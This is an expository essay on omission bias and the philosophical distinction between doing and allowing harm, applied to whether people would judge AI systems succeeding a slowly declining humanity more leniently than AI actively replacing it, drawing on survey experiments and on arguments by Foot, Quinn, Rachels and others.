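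In another story, a man wants his neighbour's parked car to roll down a hill. He can push it, remove a rock that is holding it back when its brakes are faulty, or see it rolling and fail to put a rock in its way. Removing the rock is what philosophers call enabling harm, because it takes away a barrier to a harm that something else produces. Nine of the 27 students thought pushing the car was worse than removing the rock, and 18 thought removing the rock was worse than failing to stop the car. So some people place enabling harm between doing harm and allowing it.

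In a follow-up with 20 students, the only feature that clearly mattered on its own was whether the harm would have happened if the person had not been there. Another cause, such as faulty brakes, made a difference to four students, too few to rule out chance. The samples were small and came from one university, and the researchers had already excluded 12 students who saw no moral differences in any of the stories or gave irrelevant reasons for them.

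The vaccine experiments support the same explanation. Students would accept about 7.1 deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children if the deaths came from flu that the vaccine failed to prevent, compared with about 5.5 if the vaccine itself caused them. In the first case, the parent has not caused the death, because the child would have been no safer unvaccinated.

The replication by Jamison and colleagues is weaker evidence about causes than it may seem. To measure judgments of causality, they asked whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan", and whether Ellen understood the same about the other driver. These questions are about what John and Ellen knew. Someone could be sure that John knew exactly what would happen and still think that the salad dressing, or Lendl's choice of it, was the real cause.

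### Do acts reveal worse intentions?

Acting usually takes more effort than not acting, and people can fail to act because they were not paying attention, so it is reasonable to suspect worse motives in someone who acts. Jamison and colleagues found that participants saw more intention in the acts than in the omissions, and the difference for Ellen's lie was the largest in the table above.

But ten of the 33 students who agreed that John's intentions were the same in both versions still judged the act more harshly. The train story is also evidence against intention being the whole explanation. If acting only made people's intentions seem stronger, someone who switched the train to endanger fewer men should get extra credit, just as someone who endangered more gets extra blame. Ten students ranked the helpful switch above leaving the train on the less dangerous track, but nine ranked it below.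 Baron and Ritov likewise found in *Reference points and omission bias* that people always thought worse of acts than of omissions when both led to the worse of two outcomes, but that the difference shrank or reversed when both led to the better one.

Intentions also cannot explain people's own choices. DeScioli and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether to lie by keeping quiet knows what they intend.

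Whether a harm is direct or a by-product also affects people's judgements. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated an experiment by Royzman and Baron in which an official wants to keep a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20, and the man loses his place in the queue either way. Students in Hong Kong and Americans recruited online both tended to judge lowering his score as worse, by about 0.46 or 0.47 standard deviations. Royzman and Baron had found a difference of 0.70.

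Both options in the liver story are acts, so this is not omission bias, though the two would be easy to confuse when comparing replacement with decline. Royzman and Baron also found that omission bias was weaker when the harm was indirect.

### Do acts depart from what is normal?

People react more strongly to bad outcomes when they can easily imagine things having gone differently. Someone who has an accident on an unfamiliar road he took for a change of scenery seems to deserve more pity than someone who has one on his usual way home. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) uses this idea to connect several findings about acts and omissions. If doing nothing is normal, a harmful act stands out, and it is easy to imagine the person leaving things alone instead.

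If this explanation is right, the effect should weaken or reverse when people expect action. There is evidence for this, mostly from studies of regret. People normally expect an investor who loses money by switching shares to feel worse than one who loses the same amount by keeping the same ones. When an earlier loss has made a change seem called for, the difference shrinks and can reverse, with more regret over having done nothing. Ritov and Baron also mention work with another colleague in which people favoured acting over not acting when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility.

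Willemsen and Reuter (2016) make a related criticism of the classic experiments, about what people ought to do rather than what they usually do. They argue that researchers had not made sure that the act and the omission broke equally strong rules. Almost everyone accepts a rule against lying to the police, for example, but it is less clear that a passer-by has to come forward. When Willemsen and Reuter described acts and omissions that broke equivalent rules, the difference in how people judged them disappeared, even if the person foresaw and intended the harm.

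If they are right, people judge one another by rules, most of which happen to forbid acts, and have no general tendency to think acts worse than omissions. That would still leave unexplained why people accept a strong rule against poisoning someone but only a weaker one requiring them to hand over the antidote.

A money game at Monash University in Australia provides some support for the importance of rules. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Other players could undo the loss by pressing a green button, at a shared cost of 40. If the victim still lost money, a bystander proposed fines for those who had pressed red and those who had not pressed green, and the victim accepted or rejected the proposal. Players fined the red pressers more heavily, but a large majority of those who proposed any fines also fined someone at least once for not pressing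 green.

Afterwards, about half of the players said it was fairer to fine the red pressers, 30% thought it equally fair to fine both, and 19% thought it fairer to fine those who had not helped. The extra punishment for acting came mainly from players who thought it fairer to fine the red pressers. Some of these players may have decided what was fair only after handing out the fines, so the game cannot show that their sense of fairness came first.

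In a second version of the game, players rated their agreement that pressing red was a cause of the loss at 5.3 out of 7, and their agreement that failing to press green was a cause at 4.4. The researchers detected no link between how large a difference players saw and how much they fined red pressers. This is some evidence against the idea that people punish acts more because they see them as stronger causes, but with only 23 groups of players, the researchers could easily have missed a link.

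### Are omissions harder to prove and punish?

DeScioli and colleagues suggest that people choose omissions because they expect others to condemn omissions less than actions. In their experiment, one participant had a dollar and another could take 10 or 90 cents of it. The taker had 15 seconds to decide. If time ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so letting it run out was worse for both of them than taking 90 cents.

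In the first experiment, 28% of takers let the clock run out when nobody could punish them, and 51% did when a third person could reduce their payment by up to 30 cents. In a second experiment, which also allowed takers to split the dollar equally, the proportion rose from 21% without the threat of punishment to 49% with it. Third parties punished letting the clock run out less than taking 90 cents, deducting an average of about 14 cents and 21 cents respectively in the first experiment.

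It also mattered whether the outcome came from an omission. When takers could reach the same 85-cent outcome only by actively choosing it, few did, and third parties punished it more heavily than taking 90 cents. Third parties evidently understood how bad the outcome was.

DeScioli and colleagues conclude that choosing an omission is a strategy, not a mistake. That may be true of takers who save themselves seven cents, but it doesn't explain why third parties treat them leniently. One answer is that it is usually hard to prove that someone deliberately did nothing. A recording would show that an air traffic controller sent a pilot a false message, but a controller who sent no warning might have fainted. In other experiments by DeScioli and two colleagues, participants condemned omissions more when they left a trace, such as evidence that the person had chosen not to act.

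Few people give this as their reason. When Spranca and colleagues described someone taking another customer's change, either unseen or in view of others, only four of 27 students thought being seen made it worse. DeScioli and colleagues could still be right, because people may have learned to condemn omissions less because accusations of doing nothing so often fail, and may continue to do so without thinking about evidence.

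The owners, who lost the money, rated omissions about as wrong as actions. Third parties rated letting the time run out 4.3 on a seven-point scale of wrongness and taking 90 cents 5.5. The owners rated them 4.4 and 4.6, which is not a significant difference, and the second experiment had the same result. People who have been harmed may care more about the loss than about how it happened.

### What a slow decline would trigger

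These experiments involve a few people and harms that follow within hours or days, while passive succession would involve billions of people over centuries, so applying the findings to it is inference. Still, most of the mechanisms should make people more lenient about letting humanity fade.

People would probably be strongly inclined to see omissions as weak causes of a shrinking population. Low birth rates have many other possible causes, such as housing prices and a preference for small families, and almost no single person's absence would change them. If a minister in 2200 had never been born, the population would still be shrinking. The case resembles that of the soldier who leaves the antenna pointing the wrong way, except that the soldier could have turned the antenna by himself, whereas no minister can make millions of people have larger families. Some of the leniency towards the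 minister would therefore reflect how little he could do.

Few people who let humanity fade would seem to intend it. The experiments that come closest to isolating omission bias compare acts and omissions with the same intention, so they apply better to a successionist who welcomes the decline than to a couple who stop at one child. People would also see humanity's end as a by-product of other things, such as careers and cheap machine labour, and the liver experiment suggests that they would judge it less harshly for that reason too.

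Small families are already normal in much of the world, and after a few more generations hardly anyone would remember anything else. Having only one child would not seem to need an explanation. Nearly every society also has a strong rule against killing, while few people accept a rule that they must have children. If Willemsen and Reuter are right, this difference in rules might be enough to make actively replacing humanity seem worse than letting it fade, even to people who don't generally judge acts more harshly than omissions.

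Normality could eventually favor action instead. If governments took on a duty to keep the human population from collapsing, as they now have a duty to keep drinking water safe, people would expect them to act, and doing nothing would start to look like negligence. But uncertainty about the effects of any remedy might still hold governments back. If people think about birth rates as the students thought about vaccines, they will give more weight to doubts about a new policy's side effects than to equally serious doubts about where the decline is heading.

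It would be very hard to prove who had let humanity fade, and most of those people would be dead by the time it mattered. On DeScioli and colleagues' account, this should weaken condemnation further. But people answering questions about extinction today are much like the third parties in the money game, since the loss would fall on others, far in the future. Members of the last generations who felt wronged by earlier ones might be more like the owners who lost their dollar, and care little whether anyone had acted.

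## How do people judge human extinction and succession by AI?

Researchers have asked the public how bad human extinction would be, how likely it is and how much governments should do to prevent it. But there appears to be no published experiment in which people compare an AI system wiping out humanity with AI systems taking over as humanity dwindles. The claim that people show omission bias in this comparison is therefore extrapolated from experiments about stomach aches and vaccines, and from the more general questions about extinction described here.

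### The last fifth of humanity

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which surveyed about 2,500 people from the British public, the American public and the University of Oxford's students. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad and the rest said it would not. Asked how strongly they felt that people need to prevent it, participants averaged 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also tended to think that funding its prevention was more important than funding areas such as education and health care. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be.

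The main experiments used a slightly altered version of a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. In one outcome there is no catastrophe, in another a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and in the last it kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees on the order from best to worst, so the question is which step is worse. With eight billion people, going from no catastrophe to 80% means 6.4 billion deaths, and going from 80% to 100% means another 1.6 billion. Someone who only counts deaths will find the first step four times as bad as the second. But the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild, so someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future will find the second step worse. Parfit thought so too, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

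He was right about that. In the basic version, only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans thought the last step was the greater one. The researchers call this finding extinction "uniquely bad". They also wrote four other versions and randomly assigned each participant to one of the five.

| What participants read | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
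| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A catastrophe makes 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| As in the first version, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| As in the first version, but humanity has a wonderful and very long future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

The Oxford students read only the first and last versions, and 37% of them found extinction uniquely bad in the first and 77% in the last. The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad even in the first version, so the question seems to measure something that matters to people outside a survey.

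Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually think of the victims and neglect what comes later. Anyone can work out that humanity has no future if everyone is dead, but the reminder of this in the fourth version still doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert writes that people's views on how bad extinction is may be relatively unstable, partly because most of them have not thought much about it. People who scored higher on a test of how carefully they check their first answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Thinking it over might lead people to this view, but the finding is only a correlation.

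None of the versions mentioned a successor. In the last one, participants read that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". AI systems that outlived humanity might preserve much of it, and a successionist could retell the story with AI systems enjoying the wonderful future. Some of the 77% might then find the death of the last 20% less terrible. Others might find it worse, because somebody else would be living in a world that should have belonged to their descendants.

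### When nobody dies

In the sterilisation version, the catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but nobody dies any earlier. This version comes closest to separating the loss of humanity from the killing of people. In Benatar's terms, any extinction that results is a dying-extinction rather than a killing-extinction.

The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 47% in Britain and from 19% to 29% in the United States, an average increase of about 17 percentage points. The American increase just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). So some people probably pay more attention to the end of humanity when there are no deaths to think about, but it is unclear how many.

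Most participants in both countries still found the first step worse. They may have been counting victims here too, since infertility seriously harms anyone who wants children, and the first step sterilizes four times as many people as the second. A world where 80% of people were suddenly sterile would also be short of nurses and farm workers within a few decades. So someone could judge the first step worse and still care about the end of humanity.

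Participants only compared the gaps within one version, so their answers don't show that people think sterilising everyone is as bad as killing everyone, or worse. A participant could score killing 80% of people at −85 and killing everyone at −100, but sterilising 80% at −3 and sterilising everyone at −10. She would think extinction by sterilisation is uniquely bad and extinction by killing is not, but also that killing everyone is ten times worse than sterilising everyone.

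The experiment also did not test omission bias. In both versions "a catastrophe" does the harm and no person is responsible for it, so participants were not comparing an act with an omission. Passive succession would be gentler than the sterilisation version, so people might judge it mildly simply because they see few victims. With little else to object to, those who still object will mostly be objecting to the loss of humanity.

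### Wanting humanity to last

Some people seem to care about how long humanity lasts as well as how many happy lives there are. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between, for example, a population of a billion lasting 300 years and a population of a million lasting 300,000 years. Both add up to 300 billion years of life, and the researchers also kept the total number of people and their happiness equal. People preferred the smaller population that lasted longer.

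Someone with this preference might not mind the human population falling to a million if it stayed there, but would mind it falling to zero, even if the last people lived comfortably. But the evidence comes from one study, and people may have found 300 years alarmingly soon. They might have cared much less about the difference between 300,000 years and 300 million.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets, but saw it as one of several important issues rather than the top priority. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. People said the chance would have to be around 30% for extinction to be the very highest priority.

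Reasoned arguments did little to change these priorities, but a single reminder had a large effect in Schubert and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps it is easy to change how people feel about an outcome they rarely think about, but harder to persuade them to rank it above problems they already worry about, such as crime or the cost of living.

More recent polling on AI shows a similar gap between fear and priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. Although 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Some of them may care but think nothing can be done. Voters would probably give passive succession even lower priority,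 since nobody polled today would live to see the end of it.

### AI as the successor

Surveys about AI mostly ask whether people expect it to be dangerous and who should control it, not whether they would mind it taking humanity's place. The closest questions are in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a survey of 1,099 American adults. One question, taken from a tweet, was "Which universe is the better one", and one of the answers was a universe without humans. But someone who chose that answer could have been imagining forests full of animals, so even if many people chose it, that would be weak evidence of support for AI as a successor.

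The researchers also asked about uploading human minds into computers, a kind of succession that people could choose. The question gave arguments on both sides, including that uploaded people could live longer and that they might be "no longer truly human". Participants generally opposed it. They also strongly supported bans on sentient AI and on AI-enhanced humans, the most obvious candidates to succeed humanity. Many Americans therefore seem to dislike succession even when it involves no killing. But someone might oppose uploading because they expect it to fail, or because they think the copy would be a different person and the original would die.

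*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis) analysed what Americans in 2021 and 2023 expected of a world where sentient AI is widespread, but these forecasts are not moral judgements. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 64.4% that it will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. But 65.9% also agreed that it will allow humanity to push beyond its current limits. Many people must have agreed with both the hopeful and the worried statements, so a survey about succession could get quite different answers depending on whether its questions emphasised the hopes or the worries.

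People's views on succession might also depend on what the successors were like. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) tested which features lead people to give an AI more moral consideration. Participants chose between imaginary AI systems whose features varied randomly. They chose a system that used moral judgement to a great extent about 24 percentage points more often than one that did not use it at all. A human-like body added about 16 points compared with no body, while great intelligence added only about 8.

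That is awkward for successionists who emphasise how much more intelligent than humans AI will be. If these results carry over, people would be more willing to accept a morally good successor than a clever one, and might be put off by one that consisted of server racks. But giving an AI system moral consideration can mean as little as thinking it wrong to destroy it for fun, and people can do that without wanting it to replace humanity, just as they give moral consideration to dogs without wanting dogs to replace us.

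### When people can see who is responsible

People might judge the replacement of humanity by an AI system differently if they thought about the person who built it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested a similar idea with 1,002 American adults, using a scenario about a runaway train in a mine. The train is about to hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. Switching it onto a side rail would save them but kill another miner working there.

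Each participant read about one of four decision-makers: a repairman, a repair robot, the same robot with a mention that the company's engineers had programmed it, or the engineers themselves, deciding what to program the robot to do. Participants said whether switching the train was permissible and whether the decision-maker should do it.

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and 71% said each was permitted to switch the train. When the story mentioned the engineers, the figure fell to 62% for the robot and was 63% for the engineers. Asked whether the decision-maker *should* switch the train, 73% said yes for the repairman, 79% for the robot, 68% for the robot in the story with engineers, and 65% for the engineers.

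The fall is fairly clear compared with the robot whose engineers went unmentioned, but less clear compared with the repairman. Only one of those four differences was clearly significant, and another (73% against 68%) could easily be due to chance. So the experiment is better evidence that people judge a robot more strictly when reminded that someone programmed it than that they hold engineers to a stricter standard than they do other people.

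Chen and Xie also used a large language model to sort participants' explanations of their answers. The share who appealed mainly to rules or duties rather than the number of lives saved rose from 17% for the robot to 27% for the engineers. About 14% of those judging the repairman and 12% of those judging the engineers mentioned the difference between killing and letting die, compared with 7% in each of the two groups judging the robot. The distinction between doing and allowing may therefore matter more to people when a human makes the decision. Chen and Xie did not plan this analysis in advance and regard it as tentative.

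They offer two explanations for the stricter judgements. People may object to programming a robot to sacrifice one miner because this turns a tragic exception into a policy, or they may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. Either objection would apply to engineers who deliberately built an AI system to replace humanity.

People might apply fewer rules to passive succession and judge it more leniently because it has no obvious author. The experiment makes this a reasonable guess but does not test it. In every version, someone or something is at the switch, and even the robot whose engineers go unmentioned is an agent that can decide. Participants also did not say how wrong it would be to leave the train alone. In this experiment, being stricter meant being more willing to let four people die, so a visible engineer might make people more tolerant of omissions.

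Research on beliefs about the end of the world provides related survey evidence. The researchers' questionnaire has separate questions on whether human actions or a divine force will cause the end, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. If people came to see falling birth rates as nobody's doing, they might likewise see less reason to intervene. But the comparison may not hold, because believers may think that a divine plan is good or that nobody can stop it, and people need not think either about birth rates.

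### An experiment that would test it

None of these studies varies whether someone ends humanity or lets it end. The survey in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* compared the wordings "go extinct" and "be wiped out", which sound a little like passive succession and active replacement, but it did so to see whether the wording changed how likely people thought extinction was. ORI's *The End of the World* describes a research project, begun in May 2025, on public views of extinction, and calls the existing scientific literature "scanty".

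*Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) is a philosophical essay, but its scenarios are useful material for an experiment. Akova describes ten ways for humanity to end and compares them by suffering, consent, design, legitimacy and reversibility. In one, a small group secretly releases a gas that kills everyone instantly. In another, people facing a grim future agree to die together painlessly. In all ten, humanity ends because of something people or machines do or something nobody can stop. An experiment on doing and allowing would have to add a case in which someone could easily save humanity but chooses not to.

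Suppose that only 3,000 people are left, all of them adults, living comfortably among AI systems that do nearly all the work. The setting is adapted from Akova, who has a handful of survivors agree to end humanity, and it makes unanimous consent easier to believe in than it would be for eight billion people. Their doctor wants AI to inherit the Earth. Researchers could then vary four features of the story:

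- The doctor either infects everyone with a virus, or finds that a natural virus has infected them and withholds a harmless cure.
- The virus either kills everyone painlessly in their sleep or only makes them infertile.
- Either everyone has agreed to the doctor's plan, fully informed, or nobody knows about it.
- The AI systems either have feelings, friendships and a sense of right and wrong, or feel nothing at all.

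This makes 16 stories (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), and each participant would read one. They would rate from 0 to 100 how wrong the doctor's behaviour was and, separately, how bad it is that humanity has ended. The doctor's aim is the same in every story, and researchers could check that participants saw it that way, as Spranca and colleagues did with their tennis player. A doctor has a strong duty to treat patients, so withholding the cure breaks a rule nearly as strong as the one against infecting them. This helps answer Willemsen and Reuter's complaint that classic experiments compared a strong rule with a weak one.

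The results would bear on the different explanations as follows.

| Pattern in the ratings of the doctor | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Infecting is worse than withholding the cure, by a similar amount in all the stories | Omission bias, or a belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it |
| Killing is much worse than causing infertility, but infecting is no worse than withholding the cure | Concern for the victims |
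| Infecting is worse only if nobody agreed | Concern for people's right to decide what happens to them |
| Infecting is worse only if the virus kills | A rule against killing, with no general objection to ending humanity by acting |
| Infecting and withholding the cure both seem much less wrong if the AI systems have good lives | Concern for what comes after humanity |

The results would probably combine several of these patterns. The most interesting result would be that people judge a doctor who secretly kills everyone far more harshly than one who leaves everyone infertile with their agreement, but judge infecting and withholding almost the same. The stories about these two doctors are the most like ordinary ideas of replacement and decline, so people would be judging replacement far more harshly than decline without showing any omission bias.

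Researchers would need about 160 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between acts and omissions of about 0.45 standard deviations, the average in earlier experiments. They would need many more to find out what changes the gap. If consent halved it, for example, they would need about 2,500 for the same chance of detecting the change, because they would be comparing two uncertain estimates of the gap.

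The first pattern in the table could reflect either a bias or a moral view, and ratings alone could not show which. After collecting the ratings, researchers could show participants the matching story, so that someone who had read about the infection would also read about the withheld cure, and ask whether the two doctors deserve the same judgement. If people say yes, they reject the difference between the groups' ratings, which then looks more like a bias. People who say no and can explain why hold a moral view, though it may be mistaken. Many students in the tennis experiment, who saw both endings, in effect said no.

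The story also differs from real passive succession in that the doctor could save humanity alone. Another version could have 10,000 officials who each see the birth rate falling and could raise it by a tiny amount. If people judged these officials much more leniently than the doctor who withheld the cure, that would suggest they excuse passive succession largely because no single person could stop it. Researchers could also repeat the no-consent stories with a population of eight billion, in case people care less about the end of a humanity that has already shrunk to the size of a village. They should also try several wordings of each story, since a short reminder doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

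## Why do some philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it?

Philosophers who defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm usually claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which is a more careful claim than that it is worse. A reason good enough to excuse letting someone come to harm may not be good enough to excuse harming them. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) illustrates this with Bob, who will die of a snake bite unless he gets to hospital at once. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by parking his car in its path, but then he would not reach the hospital in time, so he drives on and the boulder kills Victor. In another version, the boulder is blocking the road. Bob pushes it aside, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor.

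Most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder, although Victor dies and Bob lives either way. Philosophers call the claim behind this verdict the doctrine of doing and allowing, and much of ordinary morality depends on it. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, a survey of the debate, Woollard argues that without it, morality would either let people kill to protect their own projects or require them to give up much more than they do now to save strangers.

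### Two men and a drowning boy

The best-known attack on the doctrine is a pair of cases that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith will inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones, who would gain in the same way, goes into the bathroom planning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves no better than Smith. Since the only difference is that Smith kills and Jones lets die, he concludes that this difference does not matter in itself, and that if most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, something else makes them worse.

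The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies. Scott Hill denies that the cases are otherwise alike, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith could not get his money by waiting. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway, and he thinks this man is worse than both Smith and Jones. But the man may seem worse only because he is so keen to do the killing himself. Frances Kamm asks what we could do to Smith and Jones if it would bring the boy back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones, and anyone who agrees sees a moral difference between them.

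Warren Quinn, one of the doctrine's main defenders, accepts that Smith and Jones may be equally bad. The doctrine is about how much it takes to justify a harm, and neither man has any justification. Quinn compares break-ins by the police and by ordinary citizens. It is easier to justify the police entering a home without permission, but when they have no justification, their break-in is at least as bad as a burglar's.

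If Quinn is right, the doctrine does not predict the main result of the tennis experiment. A player who wants his opponent to fall ill has no good reason to recommend the dangerous dressing or to keep quiet about it, so someone who believes in the doctrine could condemn both choices equally. They could also judge a person who wanted humanity gone, and stood by when they could easily have saved it, just as harshly as a person who caused its end.

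Shelly Kagan objects that Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes the same difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That would be true if the wrongness of an act were the sum of separate points for the motive, the harm and the killing. But moral factors might combine differently. Suppose that wrongness has a maximum of 100 points and that letting a child drown for money already scores 100. Killing the child could not then score any higher, although killing might add 40 points in a case where the motive was better.

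Richard Trammell similarly argues that people can miss such differences. Nobody could tell two wines apart if both were full of green persimmon juice, but the wines might still be different. Jones's greed may likewise mask everything else about the case.

Kagan's objection also weakens arguments for the doctrine that rely on pairs of cases. The story of Bob and the boulder can show that people treat the distinction as important in that case, but not that they are right to, or that it matters in every case. Rachels's case of the cousins refutes the view that every killing is worse than every otherwise similar case of letting die, but few defenders hold that view. To go further, each side needs to explain why the distinction should or should not matter.

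### Rights against interference and rights to aid

Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) started the modern debate with a puzzle about two people who can each save five lives by causing one death. The driver of a runaway tram can steer away from a track with five men on it onto a track with one. A judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man.

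One explanation is that the judge intends a death, while the driver only foresees one. Foot came to think that this mattered less than whether someone is injuring people or merely failing to help them. She imagines a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. The doctors would not intend his death, since it is of no use to them, but they still must not make the gas. If they have only one large dose of a scarce drug, however, they may divide it among five patients and let a sixth, who needs all of it, die. The difference is that making the gas would injure one person in order to help others, while dividing the drug is only a choice about whom to help.

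Her argument runs as follows:

1. People have rights against interference, such as the right not to be poisoned, and rights to aid, such as a child's right to food from its parents.
2. Rights against interference are generally stronger, so it takes more to justify overriding them.
3. Someone who does harm interferes with the victim, whereas someone who merely allows harm at most withholds aid.
4. Doing harm is therefore generally harder to justify than allowing it.

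Foot supports the second premise by pointing out that parents may not commit murder to get food for their starving children, although few duties to help are stricter than theirs. She also thinks there is something wrong with people who let strangers in distant countries starve, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food. Still, she thinks allowing harm can sometimes be as serious as doing it, since a man who starves his own child to death can be as much a murderer as one who uses poison.

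In 1986 Judith Jarvis Thomson changed Philippa Foot's tram case by replacing the driver with a bystander who could turn the trolley by pulling a switch. The driver must kill either one person or five, but the bystander can let five people die without killing anyone. Most people still think the bystander may turn the trolley, which is hard to explain if, as Foot held, killing one person is harder to justify than letting five die. Thomson eventually decided that he may not. She argued that few people would turn the trolley onto themselves, and that those who would refuse are not entitled to sacrifice a stranger instead.

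Kamm answers with a case in which there are five people on each track. If killing and letting die were equally bad, the bystander could toss a coin to decide whether to turn the trolley, but he clearly must leave it alone. So even if he may kill one to save five, the fact that he would be killing still counts against turning the trolley.

A more basic problem is that Foot's second premise, that rights against interference are stronger than rights to aid, is very close to her conclusion. Someone who doubts that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it will also doubt this premise.

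### A say over one's own body

Quinn tries to provide the missing reason. He first rules out the idea that rights to aid are stronger than rights against being harmed. If they were, we should be willing to kill two people to save one. But the two would then be in danger of death and would have a right to our help, and their two rights would outweigh the right of the one, so we would be required both to kill them and to save them.

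If rights against interference and rights to aid were instead equally strong, other people would be allowed to kill you whenever they gained more by your death than you lost. Your own refusal would never decide the matter. Quinn concludes that your body would not really be yours but would belong to the human community, which could use it for whatever did the most good. On this argument, people have a real say over their bodies only if rights against interference are stronger than rights to aid.

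The person who holds the right can also waive it. If harming people were just as wrong when they wanted it, the right would give them no special say over their own bodies. Quinn's defence therefore explains why consent can make so much difference to whether a harm is wrong.

Frances Howard-Snyder replies that Quinn has shown only that some rights must take priority. We could give priority to rights over the upper half of the body and let people do what they liked to the lower half whenever it was useful. That would be silly, but it would give everybody some say, and Quinn's argument doesn't explain why we should draw the line between doing and allowing instead. To explain that, we need to know what distinguishes doing from allowing.

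### How to tell doing from allowing

A person can do harm by failing to act. Foot remarks that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance. A person can also allow harm by acting, as in a case Jeff McMahan describes. A thief takes a rich man's wallet to pay for an operation without which the thief will be disfigured, and the rich man chases him and gets it back. Although the rich man has acted, he has only refused to pay for the operation.

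The students who judged the stories about radio messages and rolling cars seemed to care whether the harm would have happened without the agent. This is a natural test for telling doing from allowing, but it gives the wrong answer in some cases. Kagan imagines a king whose younger brother wastes his inheritance, begs for food and starves when the king refuses. If the king had never existed, his brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so by this test the king killed him. Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death when a colleague would have done the same in his absence, so by this test the officer merely allowed the death.

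Under Jonathan Bennett's test, an agent allowed a harm if most of the ways he could have moved at the time would have led to it, and did the harm if most would not have. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because almost anything else he might have done would have left it alive. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car allows its death, because only a few movements would have saved it.

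In Quinn's counterexample, a man called Henry is near a motion detector that will set off an explosion and kill Bill if Henry moves at all. Almost everything Henry could do would kill Bill, so by Bennett's test, if Henry waves his arm he merely allows Bill's death. In a companion case, dust will settle on a circuit and trigger the explosion unless Henry moves, and by Bennett's test, if he sits still he kills Bill. Bennett answers that people can do harm by keeping still. If you find yourself sitting on a patient's chest and stay there until she suffocates, you have killed her. Bennett is right about this, but his answer does not address the case in which Henry waves his arm.

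Howard-Snyder's other counterexample is Sassan, an assassin who shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have ended with Victor dead, so by Bennett's test he too only allowed the death. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the companion survey, Woollard traces this problem to the assumption that a person who does harm must make the difference to whether it happens. Sassan murders Victor even though he may make no difference to whether Victor dies.

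A better test is whether the agent's conduct is part of the sequence of events leading to the harm. Foot distinguished four ways a person can be related to such a sequence, and the boulder can illustrate all of them.

| Relation to the harm | Example | Foot's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Bob pushes the boulder towards Victor. | Doing |
| Sustaining | The boulder is coming to rest, and Bob gives it another push. | Doing |
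| Enabling | Bob removes a log that would have stopped the boulder. | Allowing |
| Forbearing to prevent | Bob could put a log in the boulder's way but does not. | Allowing |

An agent can merely allow a harm even if the danger did not exist before he decided not to help. Quinn imagines a man who usually fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead. The neighbour was in no obvious danger while he could expect the visit, but without it he freezes to death. The man has still only allowed the death, because the cold killed his neighbour and he did not cause the cold.

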